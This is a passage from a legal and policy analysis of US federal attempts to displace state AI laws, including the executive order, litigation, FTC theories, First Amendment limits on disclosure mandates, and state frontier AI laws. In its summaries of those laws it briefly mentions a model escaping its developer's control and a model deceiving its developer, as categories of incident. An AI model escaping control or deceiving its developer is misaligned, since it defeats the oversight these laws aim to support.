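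The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. It barred them from proposing to displace lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed bill, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

### The task force in court

The Attorney General created the task force one day before the deadline, in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the members come from the department's senior offices, including that of the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) notes that creating the group did not change any company's obligations under state law. The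 government needs a court ruling to change those obligations.

The government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order seems to have been its challenge to a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination", according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The law, which was to take effect on 30 June 2026, required developers of AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and school admissions to take reasonable care to prevent discriminatory results. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit two weeks later. The court allowed it to join, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

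The Justice Department based its case on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection rather than on preemption. It argued that Colorado was making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument would be of little use against a law that makes frontier developers publish their plans for catastrophic risk, because such a law does not involve race or sex.

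Colorado repealed the law and enacted an amended version on 14 May, so the court may never rule on the department's argument. It is also unclear whether the task force was responsible for the filing. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not answer when a reporter asked.

In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government argue a point without joining the case. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported that the White House had said it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children. The Minnesota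 filing suggests that states should not rely much on that assurance.

The Justice Department set up another AI task force in November to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The missing list and the FCC's disclosure standard

The Commerce Department's list has no legal force of its own, but other parts of the order depend on it. A state becomes ineligible for some broadband money only if Commerce has identified one of its laws as onerous, and the FCC's 90-day period begins only when Commerce publishes the list. Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* (2026), written about two months after the deadline, described the list and the FCC proceeding as stalled. Commerce does not appear to have published the list by December.

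The order's instruction to the FCC is the most direct threat to state frontier AI laws. Those laws mainly require developers to disclose and report information, and Trump told the FCC to consider a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" that would preempt conflicting state laws. But the order cites no statute that would let the FCC adopt one. Congress gave the agency authority over communication by wire and radio. If that authority does not let the FCC impose net neutrality on the companies that carry internet traffic, it is hard to see how it would cover a developer's safety tests, which involve no communications service.

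### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC voted 2–0 to propose its policy statement and published it on 1 July, nearly four months late. Under the proposed statement, a company engages in deception if it secretly distorts an AI system's answers to serve an ideological aim. The agency says in a press release that a state law such as Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC, 2026).

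The argument is that users expect accurate answers, so a company that alters them for another purpose without saying so deceives its users. If a state law requires the alteration, the company cannot obey that law without breaking the federal ban on deception. Generic drug manufacturers won in the Supreme Court with a similar argument.

Those manufacturers could not independently satisfy both laws, but AI companies can. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that, under the FTC's proposal, a company can avoid deception by telling users clearly and repeatedly that its system puts certain objectives ahead of their requests. A company in Colorado could therefore comply with both laws by adjusting its model to prevent discrimination and telling its users. The FTC would have to show that a state law both required the change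 and prevented the company from disclosing it.

The state attorneys general also pointed out that the FTC concedes its statute has no preemption clause, and that states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it since its early years. They questioned whether users expect a hiring tool to break discrimination law in the name of accuracy. Moriarty (2026) argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the agency made no real case for implied preemption.

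A policy statement does not bind courts, and after *Loper Bright* judges will interpret the FTC Act for themselves. A formal FTC regulation against a specific deceptive practice would have a better claim to displace a conflicting state law, but it would take much longer and require evidence that the practice is widespread. The Colorado law that the FTC used as its example no longer existed by the time the agency published the proposal.

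Even if the theory is correct, it has little bearing on laws that only make developers publish information, because those laws do not require a model to change its answers. It might matter more if a state required models to refuse certain requests, since accurate instructions for making a nerve agent are literally a "truthful output." But developers already announce that their models refuse such requests, so users could hardly claim that the refusal deceived them.

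### Conditions on federal money

The federal government can also offer states money on condition that they regulate less. The Supreme Court set out the limits in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5% of certain highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court upheld the condition because Congress had stated it clearly and it did not require states to do anything unconstitutional. The condition was also related to the purpose of the money, since young drivers were crossing state lines to drink. Finally, the sum was less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget, small enough to leave the state a real choice.

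In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven Supreme Court justices held that a condition on federal funding was unconstitutionally coercive. Chief Justice Roberts called it "a gun to the head". The Affordable Care Act extended Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, to more adults. A state that refused to take part could lose all its existing Medicaid money, which made up more than 10% of an average state's budget.

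The order applies to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, for which Congress provided about $42 billion in 2021. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after they have paid for new networks. States would have trouble proving coercion because the order threatens only part of their allocations. The average allocation is somewhat less than $1 billion over several years, based on figures in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

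States have a much stronger argument that Congress never imposed this condition. The 2021 statute does not mention state AI laws, so a state that joined the programme could not have known that passing one would put the money at risk. Congress controls federal spending, and officials cannot add conditions that it has not authorised. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Trump on this ground when he tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials.

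The connection between the money and the condition is also weak. Trump told Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband networks, presumably to satisfy the test in *Dole*. But a drinking age directly affects road safety, while a law on AI in hiring has no obvious effect on whether a company can lay cable to a farm. The order limits the condition to what federal law allows, which may be very little.

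Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to sue if the administration withdrew his state's funds, according to MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*. A state that sues before the government withholds money or formally threatens to will probably face the objection that it has not yet been harmed.

### Whether states back down anyway

A weak legal claim can still delay a state law. The Justice Department sued California over its net neutrality law on the day the governor signed it in 2018, and California agreed not to enforce the law while the *Mozilla* case was pending. Although California won in court, the law did not take effect until 2021, more than two years after it was signed. A similar delay would matter more in AI, where developers may replace their models several times in that period.

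Colorado's repeal came five weeks after xAI sued, so the suit may have hastened it. The repeal is poor evidence that the executive order worked, however. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once when Trump signed the order, and efforts to amend or delay it again were under way by the time xAI sued. Many businesses also had their own reasons for opposing the discrimination rules that the FTC and the Justice Department criticized.

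Nationally, Brennen counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, though ten of the remaining states were still in session. If the threat to broadband money caused the decline, states with larger allocations should have been less likely to legislate. The data fit that prediction only if California, which had not yet passed an AI law in 2026, is counted among the states without new laws. Those states then had average allocations of $921 million, compared with $742 million for states with new laws. Moving California to the other group changes the averages to $780 million and $874 million, respectively.

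The subjects of the laws also changed. States passed more laws on consumer protection, and more on child safety and data centres, two subjects the order had instructed White House advisers to leave alone. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed to this change. Voters in both parties also worry about chatbots and children, so legislators might well have made the change without the order.

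The clearest sign of deterrence is a Los Angeles Times report that some Republican state leaders had cited the order when they blocked AI measures, though others supported bipartisan safeguards. A legislative leader who does not want to oppose the president can let a bill die without asking whether the order is lawful, and no court will review that decision. Even so, states had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and Illinois legislators had sent their governor a frontier AI bill modelled partly on California's and New York's.

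Party loyalty also gives the White House less influence over Democratic-run states. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats flipped six governorships in the November 2026 elections, for a total of 30, and won attorney general offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. Those attorneys general will decide whether to defend their states' AI laws or challenge a loss of federal funds. A later president could also revoke the order without Congress, which isn't true of a preemption clause in a statute. A state that postpones a bill because of the order may therefore need to wait only for a new administration.

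## Constitutional limits on state disclosure laws

A new president could revoke Trump's order but not the Constitution's limits on state disclosure laws, which apply even where Congress has passed no statute. California's Proposition 65 required businesses to warn that the state knew glyphosate, the weedkiller ingredient at issue in *Durnell*, to cause cancer. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that the warning violated the First Amendment. The EPA and most other regulators disagreed with the warning, so the state was making companies take one side of a scientific dispute. The ruling came more than two years before *Durnell* and did not rest on the federal pesticide statute.

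### Three levels of First Amendment review

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and companies have that right too. A state can still require them to disclose some things, but how strong a reason it needs depends on what it wants them to say.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients among women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and Ohio disciplined him partly for not adding that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because consumers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has very little constitutional interest in withholding facts.

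Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it offers if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, have since accepted other purposes, such as protecting health.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed that a disclosure can easily fall outside that test. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court ruled against the state by five votes to four. The notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and abortion was a controversial subject. Unlicensed clinics had to disclose that they had no licence, which was true and about themselves. But this rule failed even the lenient test,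 because California had no evidence that the public was confused and required the notice in advertisements in as many as 13 languages.

The majority said it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible", but this is of limited help to a state that wants to require disclosures about a new danger.

| Test | What it usually covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
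| *Zauderer* | Uncontroversial facts about a company's own products or services | A reasonable link to a legitimate purpose, without undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going much further than it needs to |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |

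Strict scrutiny applies to many laws that restrict speech because of its subject, and few laws survive it. Lawsuits over disclosure are therefore largely about which test applies. In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit used strict scrutiny against a California law protecting workers who skip meetings where employers give their views on politics or religion (*California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, Tallman 2026).

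### Reports about harmful content online

California lost two such cases in 2024. The first concerned AB 587, which required large social media companies to send the attorney general a report twice a year for publication. Companies had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they had done about posts in each. A trial judge initially applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand.

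In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed. It applied strict scrutiny because the reports did not advertise anything and because deciding what counts as hate speech or disinformation is a contested political judgement. It thought California could have learned much of what it wanted by asking companies whether they moderated a category of speech, without making them define it. The state settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

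The other law required online businesses to write a report before launching a new feature that children were likely to use. The report had to assess whether the feature's design could expose children to harmful content and include a plan to reduce the risk. The attorney general could demand these reports but had to keep them confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional despite this confidentiality, because it made companies form opinions about which content harms children and pressed them to censor that content on the state's behalf.

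The judges accepted, however, that a state might be able to make companies measure certain other risks and report them to the government. They were troubled here because the risk was that children would see speech the state disapproved of.

### California's climate disclosure laws

A November 2026 ruling applied these distinctions to two California climate disclosure laws, SB 253 and SB 261. SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report three kinds of greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers those from the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers those of suppliers, customers and others in its value chain. SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

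Business groups sued in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main challenger, argued in its *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* (2025) that the emissions reports did not concern a product on offer and were neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. The trial judge had disagreed and refused to block either law. He applied *Zauderer* to the emissions reports and intermediate scrutiny to the risk reports, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

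On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to let California keep requiring Scope 1 and 2 reports, the first of which were due the next day, but to block the requirement for Scope 3 reports and all of SB 261.

The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they give facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, lenders and insurers. It compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The judges did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the reporting requirement passed intermediate scrutiny anyway. California could cite studies in which emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under this kind of mandatory reporting.

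The Scope 3 requirement failed because it concerns other people's conduct. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages. The majority thought the results too unreliable, and too remote from investors' decisions, to count as commercial speech or to survive strict scrutiny. California also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

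SB 261 required companies to disclose predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judgements about how climate change should affect their strategy. The majority regarded these as opinions on a disputed political subject. It suggested that California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or, if it wanted lower emissions, regulate them directly.

This line is easy to apply but harder to justify. Investors may learn more from a company's honest view of its risks than from how much carbon dioxide it emitted last year, and federal securities law has long required public companies to describe the main risks to their business. But the majority's concern about prediction has some merit. A state that chooses the questions can push companies towards the answers it wants, and nobody can check a forecast the way they can check an electricity bill.

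The ruling is preliminary. The court decided only which claims would probably succeed and told the trial judge to consider whether Scope 3 can be separated from the rest of SB 253. The law provides that it can, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. Judge Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked both laws entirely. In his view, a fact about a company does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. If the Supreme Court adopted his view, many kinds of corporate disclosure would need a new legal defence.

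Courts have applied the same limit to Republican-led states. On 31 October a federal judge blocked an Oklahoma law that required proxy advisers, the firms that advise shareholders how to vote, to disclose more when they recommended voting against management. Simpson Thacher (2026) reports similar rulings in Kansas, Indiana and Texas.

### xAI's suit over training data

The first major test for AI disclosure laws is xAI's suit against California's AB 2013. Since January 2026, this law has required developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources and owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that developers do not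 have to release the data itself or their models' internal design.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 with three claims. It argued that the law compels speech and discriminates against the company's viewpoint, that publication would destroy the value of its trade secrets and so take its property without compensation, and that the law is too vague to follow.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had offered only generalities and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing, which did not help xAI's case. The judge applied intermediate scrutiny to the speech claim.

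xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

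xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than the one Bernal used. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger other state laws, including the three on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Even intermediate scrutiny would give developers better grounds for suing over them.

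The climate ruling came nine days before the hearing and mostly helps California. A training-data summary describes how a developer made its own product, much as a Scope 1 report describes a company's own emissions, and neither requires a forecast. The requirement most open to challenge is probably the question about copyrighted material, because a developer may have to reach a legal conclusion about millions of works that other people own. A court could strike down that requirement and still make developers disclose dates, sizes and sources.

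### Selling across state lines

A separate limit comes from the Constitution's grant of power to Congress over interstate commerce. Courts have long inferred from this grant that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade, even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause. Some companies argued that it also barred any state law whose practical effect was to control business outside the state.

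The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that broad argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in states such as Iowa would bear most of the cost. Eleven years earlier, in *National Meat*, the Court had held that a federal statute on slaughterhouses preempted a California ban on selling certain pork, but no federal statute governed the pens. The Court held in *Ross* that a company that chooses to sell in a state must normally follow that state's laws, even if that means changing how it works elsewhere.

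The producers also relied on an older test, under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. They lost on this too, by five votes to four, but the five justices in the majority disagreed about why. Three of them thought judges had no way to weigh the welfare of pigs against the cost of pork. Six justices, including the four dissenters, were willing to keep some form of balancing, so a company with strong evidence of a law's cost could still bring this kind of challenge.

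In *Ross*, the Court also distinguished an earlier case about an Illinois law that could block corporate takeovers even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. A state law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state is therefore still open to challenge.

Trump's order directed the Justice Department's task force to sue states on grounds including interstate commerce, and xAI has already made that argument against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued in its complaint that the law "imposes onerous, nationwide requirements", according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). The company, which has its headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado, objected that the state was regulating work done entirely elsewhere, as Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective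 Date* (2026) explains. Colorado has since replaced the law, so a court may never decide this point either.

Developers challenging a rule about training could claim a larger burden than pork producers did, because a farm can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, while training a second frontier model for one state would be extremely expensive. But a larger burden does not make the rule discriminatory, and after *Ross* a nationwide effect is not enough by itself to invalidate it. More than two dozen states supported the challenge to California's climate laws, arguing that California was making policy for the whole country, according to Legal Newsline's *Court puts half of CA biz emissions reporting regime on hold*. The trial judge dismissed the interstate-commerce claim in February 2025.

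A duty to publish is easier to defend than a duty to train a model differently, because one document on a website can satisfy many states. The burden would grow if each state demanded its own format or deadlines. A state's rule would be most vulnerable if it governed how a Texas laboratory uses a model internally before anyone in the regulating state can obtain it. The state could argue that a cyberattack or an epidemic would cross its border, but no court seems to have decided whether that kind of risk is a sufficient connection to the state.

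### Which frontier AI duties are most exposed

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 in court by early December 2026. It is less clear whether anyone has sued over the RAISE Act or SB 315, but no court is known to have ruled on either. Large developers already publish safety documents voluntarily, so many may see little to gain from suing. If one did sue, its First Amendment claim would be much stronger against some duties than others.

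| Duty | Closest precedent | First Amendment exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Letting an outside auditor inspect the company | Ordinary inspection and record-keeping rules | Low |
| Reporting an incident to an agency | Oregon's drug-price reports, upheld | Low if the report is factual |
| Publishing test results | Scope 1 and 2 emissions, allowed so far | Moderate |
| Publishing an opinion about catastrophic risk | SB 261 and the social media reports, blocked | High |

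An audit requirement mostly regulates conduct, because the developer has to open its records and answer questions but need not tell the public anything. The National Law Review's *Not Being an Ostrich Does Not Mean You Have to Crow* draws the same distinction in company law, where directors may have a duty to find out about risks that the government could not force the company to discuss publicly. A state audit law is more open to constitutional challenge if it also makes the developer publish the auditor's conclusions, particularly judgements about whether the company is safe rather than findings about whether it followed its own plan.

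For incident reports, the most useful precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon required drug manufacturers to report pricing information to a state agency. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny. A report that a model's safeguards failed on a particular day is also factual and concerns the developer's own product. The children's design case shows that reporting confidentially to an agency does not make every question acceptable, so a state would be safer asking what happened than what might happen next.

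Test results are factual too, but requiring companies to publish them raises two further objections. The choice of tests may be contentious if a state requires a benchmark that many researchers think measures the wrong thing. Results may also reveal trade secrets. Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 that required cigarette companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. A federal appeals court held that federal law did not preempt it, but in 2002 the same court struck it down as a taking of the companies' trade secrets. A frontier AI law that lets developers withhold trade secrets from the published results is much less likely to fail for that reason.

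Opinions about catastrophic risk are the hardest disclosures for a state to compel. Suppose a state made each developer publish its estimate of the chance that its next model would help someone kill a thousand people. The developer would have to predict the behaviour of strangers and take a side on a question that divides experts, so the estimate would resemble the reports required by SB 261 more than a Scope 1 report. The state could reply that the danger comes from the developer's own product, whereas SB 261 required companies to report how outside events might affect them. It could also cite the passage in *NetChoice* that left open the possibility of requiring reports on risks other than disfavoured speech. Both arguments are reasonable, but that passage concerned reports to the government, and a law compelling a public forecast would still risk being struck down.

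A frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer explains how it manages such risks, contains both facts and opinions. "We test every model for its ability to find software flaws" is a fact about the company, while "Our remaining risk is acceptable" is an opinion. Legislators can reduce the risk of a constitutional challenge by asking which tests a developer runs, what results would make it delay a release and who makes the decision, and by letting the developer use its own definitions. They should also explain how the answers help customers, investors and insurers. The public and governments may be the main readers of a safety framework, but the Ninth Circuit tied commercial speech to commercial decisions. Evidence of benefits will be harder to supply than it was for emissions, because AI safety disclosure laws are too new for comparable studies.

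A law that requires only facts, not opinions, lets a developer describe a two-day test accurately without ever saying whether two days is enough. A state could avoid much of this difficulty by regulating testing directly, since a duty to test for a month compels no opinion. The First Amendment may therefore leave a state freer to impose a demanding safety rule than to require a candid public explanation, although developers would resist the safety rule harder. Rules about what a model may say can still be challenged on First Amendment grounds. In its Colorado suit, xAI claimed that making it alter its chatbot's answers also violated its freedom of speech.

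### What binds Congress too

The First Amendment limits disclosure laws passed by Congress as well as those passed by states. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the government's first set of pictures for cigarette packs under the 2009 Act. Another upheld a redesigned set in 2024, treating the pictures as factual and uncontroversial. Congress also required companies to investigate and report whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The courts left most of the reporting requirements in place, but held that the government could not make a company declare that its own products had not been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal law that compelled developers to give opinions about catastrophic risk would face much the same objections as a state one.

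The interstate-commerce limit restricts only the states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, so Congress can permit state laws that the limit would otherwise forbid. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that fell only on out-of-state insurers, because Congress had authorised states to regulate and tax insurance. A federal AI law could likewise let states apply their own frontier rules to developers based elsewhere. That would protect those rules from challenges under the interstate-commerce limit, but Congress could not authorise a state to violate the First Amendment.

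A federal law that both requires disclosure and preempts state rules could leave developers with no disclosure duty. Suppose Congress required developers to publish their views on catastrophic risk and barred states from regulating the subject. If a court struck down the duty but found that the preemption clause could stand without it, neither federal nor state law would require developers to publish anything on the subject. Congress could prevent this by making the clause apply only while the federal duty is in force.

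## State frontier AI laws and the federal bills to displace them

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI models. These laws rely mainly on disclosure, so developers could challenge parts of them under the First Amendment. So far, though, the more serious threat has come from Congress. The first federal proposals would have displaced such laws without replacing them. By July 2026, the leading House bill would have imposed most of the same duties nationally, and a few stricter ones.

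### What the three state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve specific conduct by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

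SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it decides whether a model is too dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it protects the model's weights, the learned values that a thief would need to run a copy. The company must review the framework every year, publish any material change within 30 days, and do what the framework says. Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a shorter transparency report when it releases a new model. But the law sets no minimum amount of testing and no maximum level of risk, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework.

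New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on release, cut the largest fine to $3 million and brought the rest much closer to SB 53. In spring 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which is similar but also requires outside audits.

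The table relies largely on the comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
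| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | None specific to AI | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Ownership filings with the state | None | Large developers | Large developers |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
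| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Law since 2026 |

Illinois's audit requirement is probably the most important difference between the state laws. In California and New York, developers describe their own safety work, and officials have no routine way to verify the description. Illinois requires an outside auditor to check it. Whistleblowers can also reveal some inaccuracies, which is why California and Illinois require developers to tell employees about their rights.

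Under the state laws, a theft of model weights generally counts as a "critical safety incident", and so triggers the incident deadlines, only if it leads to actual harm. If hackers copied a model but had not yet used it, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident.

SB 53 itself preempts any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot pass its own version. California's legislators thus accepted the industry's argument for a single set of rules, at least within their state.

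Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead, and breaking it counts as breaking SB 53. Companies would avoid filing the same report twice, with no need for federal preemption. But the arrangement covers only incident reports, and California decides whether a federal rule qualifies.

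### Preemption with almost nothing in return

In May 2025, before any of the three laws existed, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI, but not laws that made AI easier to use. It imposed no federal safety duties on developers.

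Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Senator Ted Cruz, then withdrew her support and proposed removing the moratorium from the budget bill. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. That count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. The defeat was still serious, because the Senate can pass this type of budget bill by a simple majority rather than the 60 votes that most bills require.

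House Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected, and Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws days later.

The industry's case for preemption at this stage was mostly economic. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a law like SB 53, which affects a few very large companies.

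The White House opposed even modest state rules on frontier AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, proposed a bill that, much like SB 53, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote but died in the Senate.

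In a legislative framework published on 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection".

Sen. Marsha Blackburn had meanwhile outlined a different bargain. The full title of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", but the bill would also require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. This duty goes beyond the state frontier laws in one respect, because developers write their own frameworks under those laws but could not decide how much care the duty requires.

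### The Great American AI Act draft

The debate changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Bullock writes that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks caused a "remarkable shift", most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about national security. In early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

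Days later, on 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI and enforced laws that apply to every industry.

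In return, developers would have taken on federal duties largely copied from the states, including frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. The draft also went further than any of the three states on audits. Every six months, a large developer would have had to bring in an independent verification organization (IVO), an outside body federally licensed to assess how developers manage risk. The IVO would have checked whether the developer was following the rules and whether its precautions were adequate. By contrast, a framework that promised very little testing could satisfy SB 53.

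The draft was weaker on other points. It kept California's 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents, while New York and Illinois allow three days. It left out the ownership filings that those two states require. It did not count a model deceiving its developer as an incident, although it would have covered thefts and other events that had not yet harmed anyone. Its frontier rules would have exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

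The fines are harder to compare. The draft allowed up to $1 million per violation and counted each day separately, so a developer that left its framework unpublished for 30 days could have owed $30 million. Under SB 53, a court might treat the same delay as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum nonetheless thinks the state laws may be stricter, because they do not clearly prevent a court from finding several violations in one day.

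A document from Trahan's office said the three state laws would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes. The document also listed California's AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging in court, among the laws the draft would preempt.

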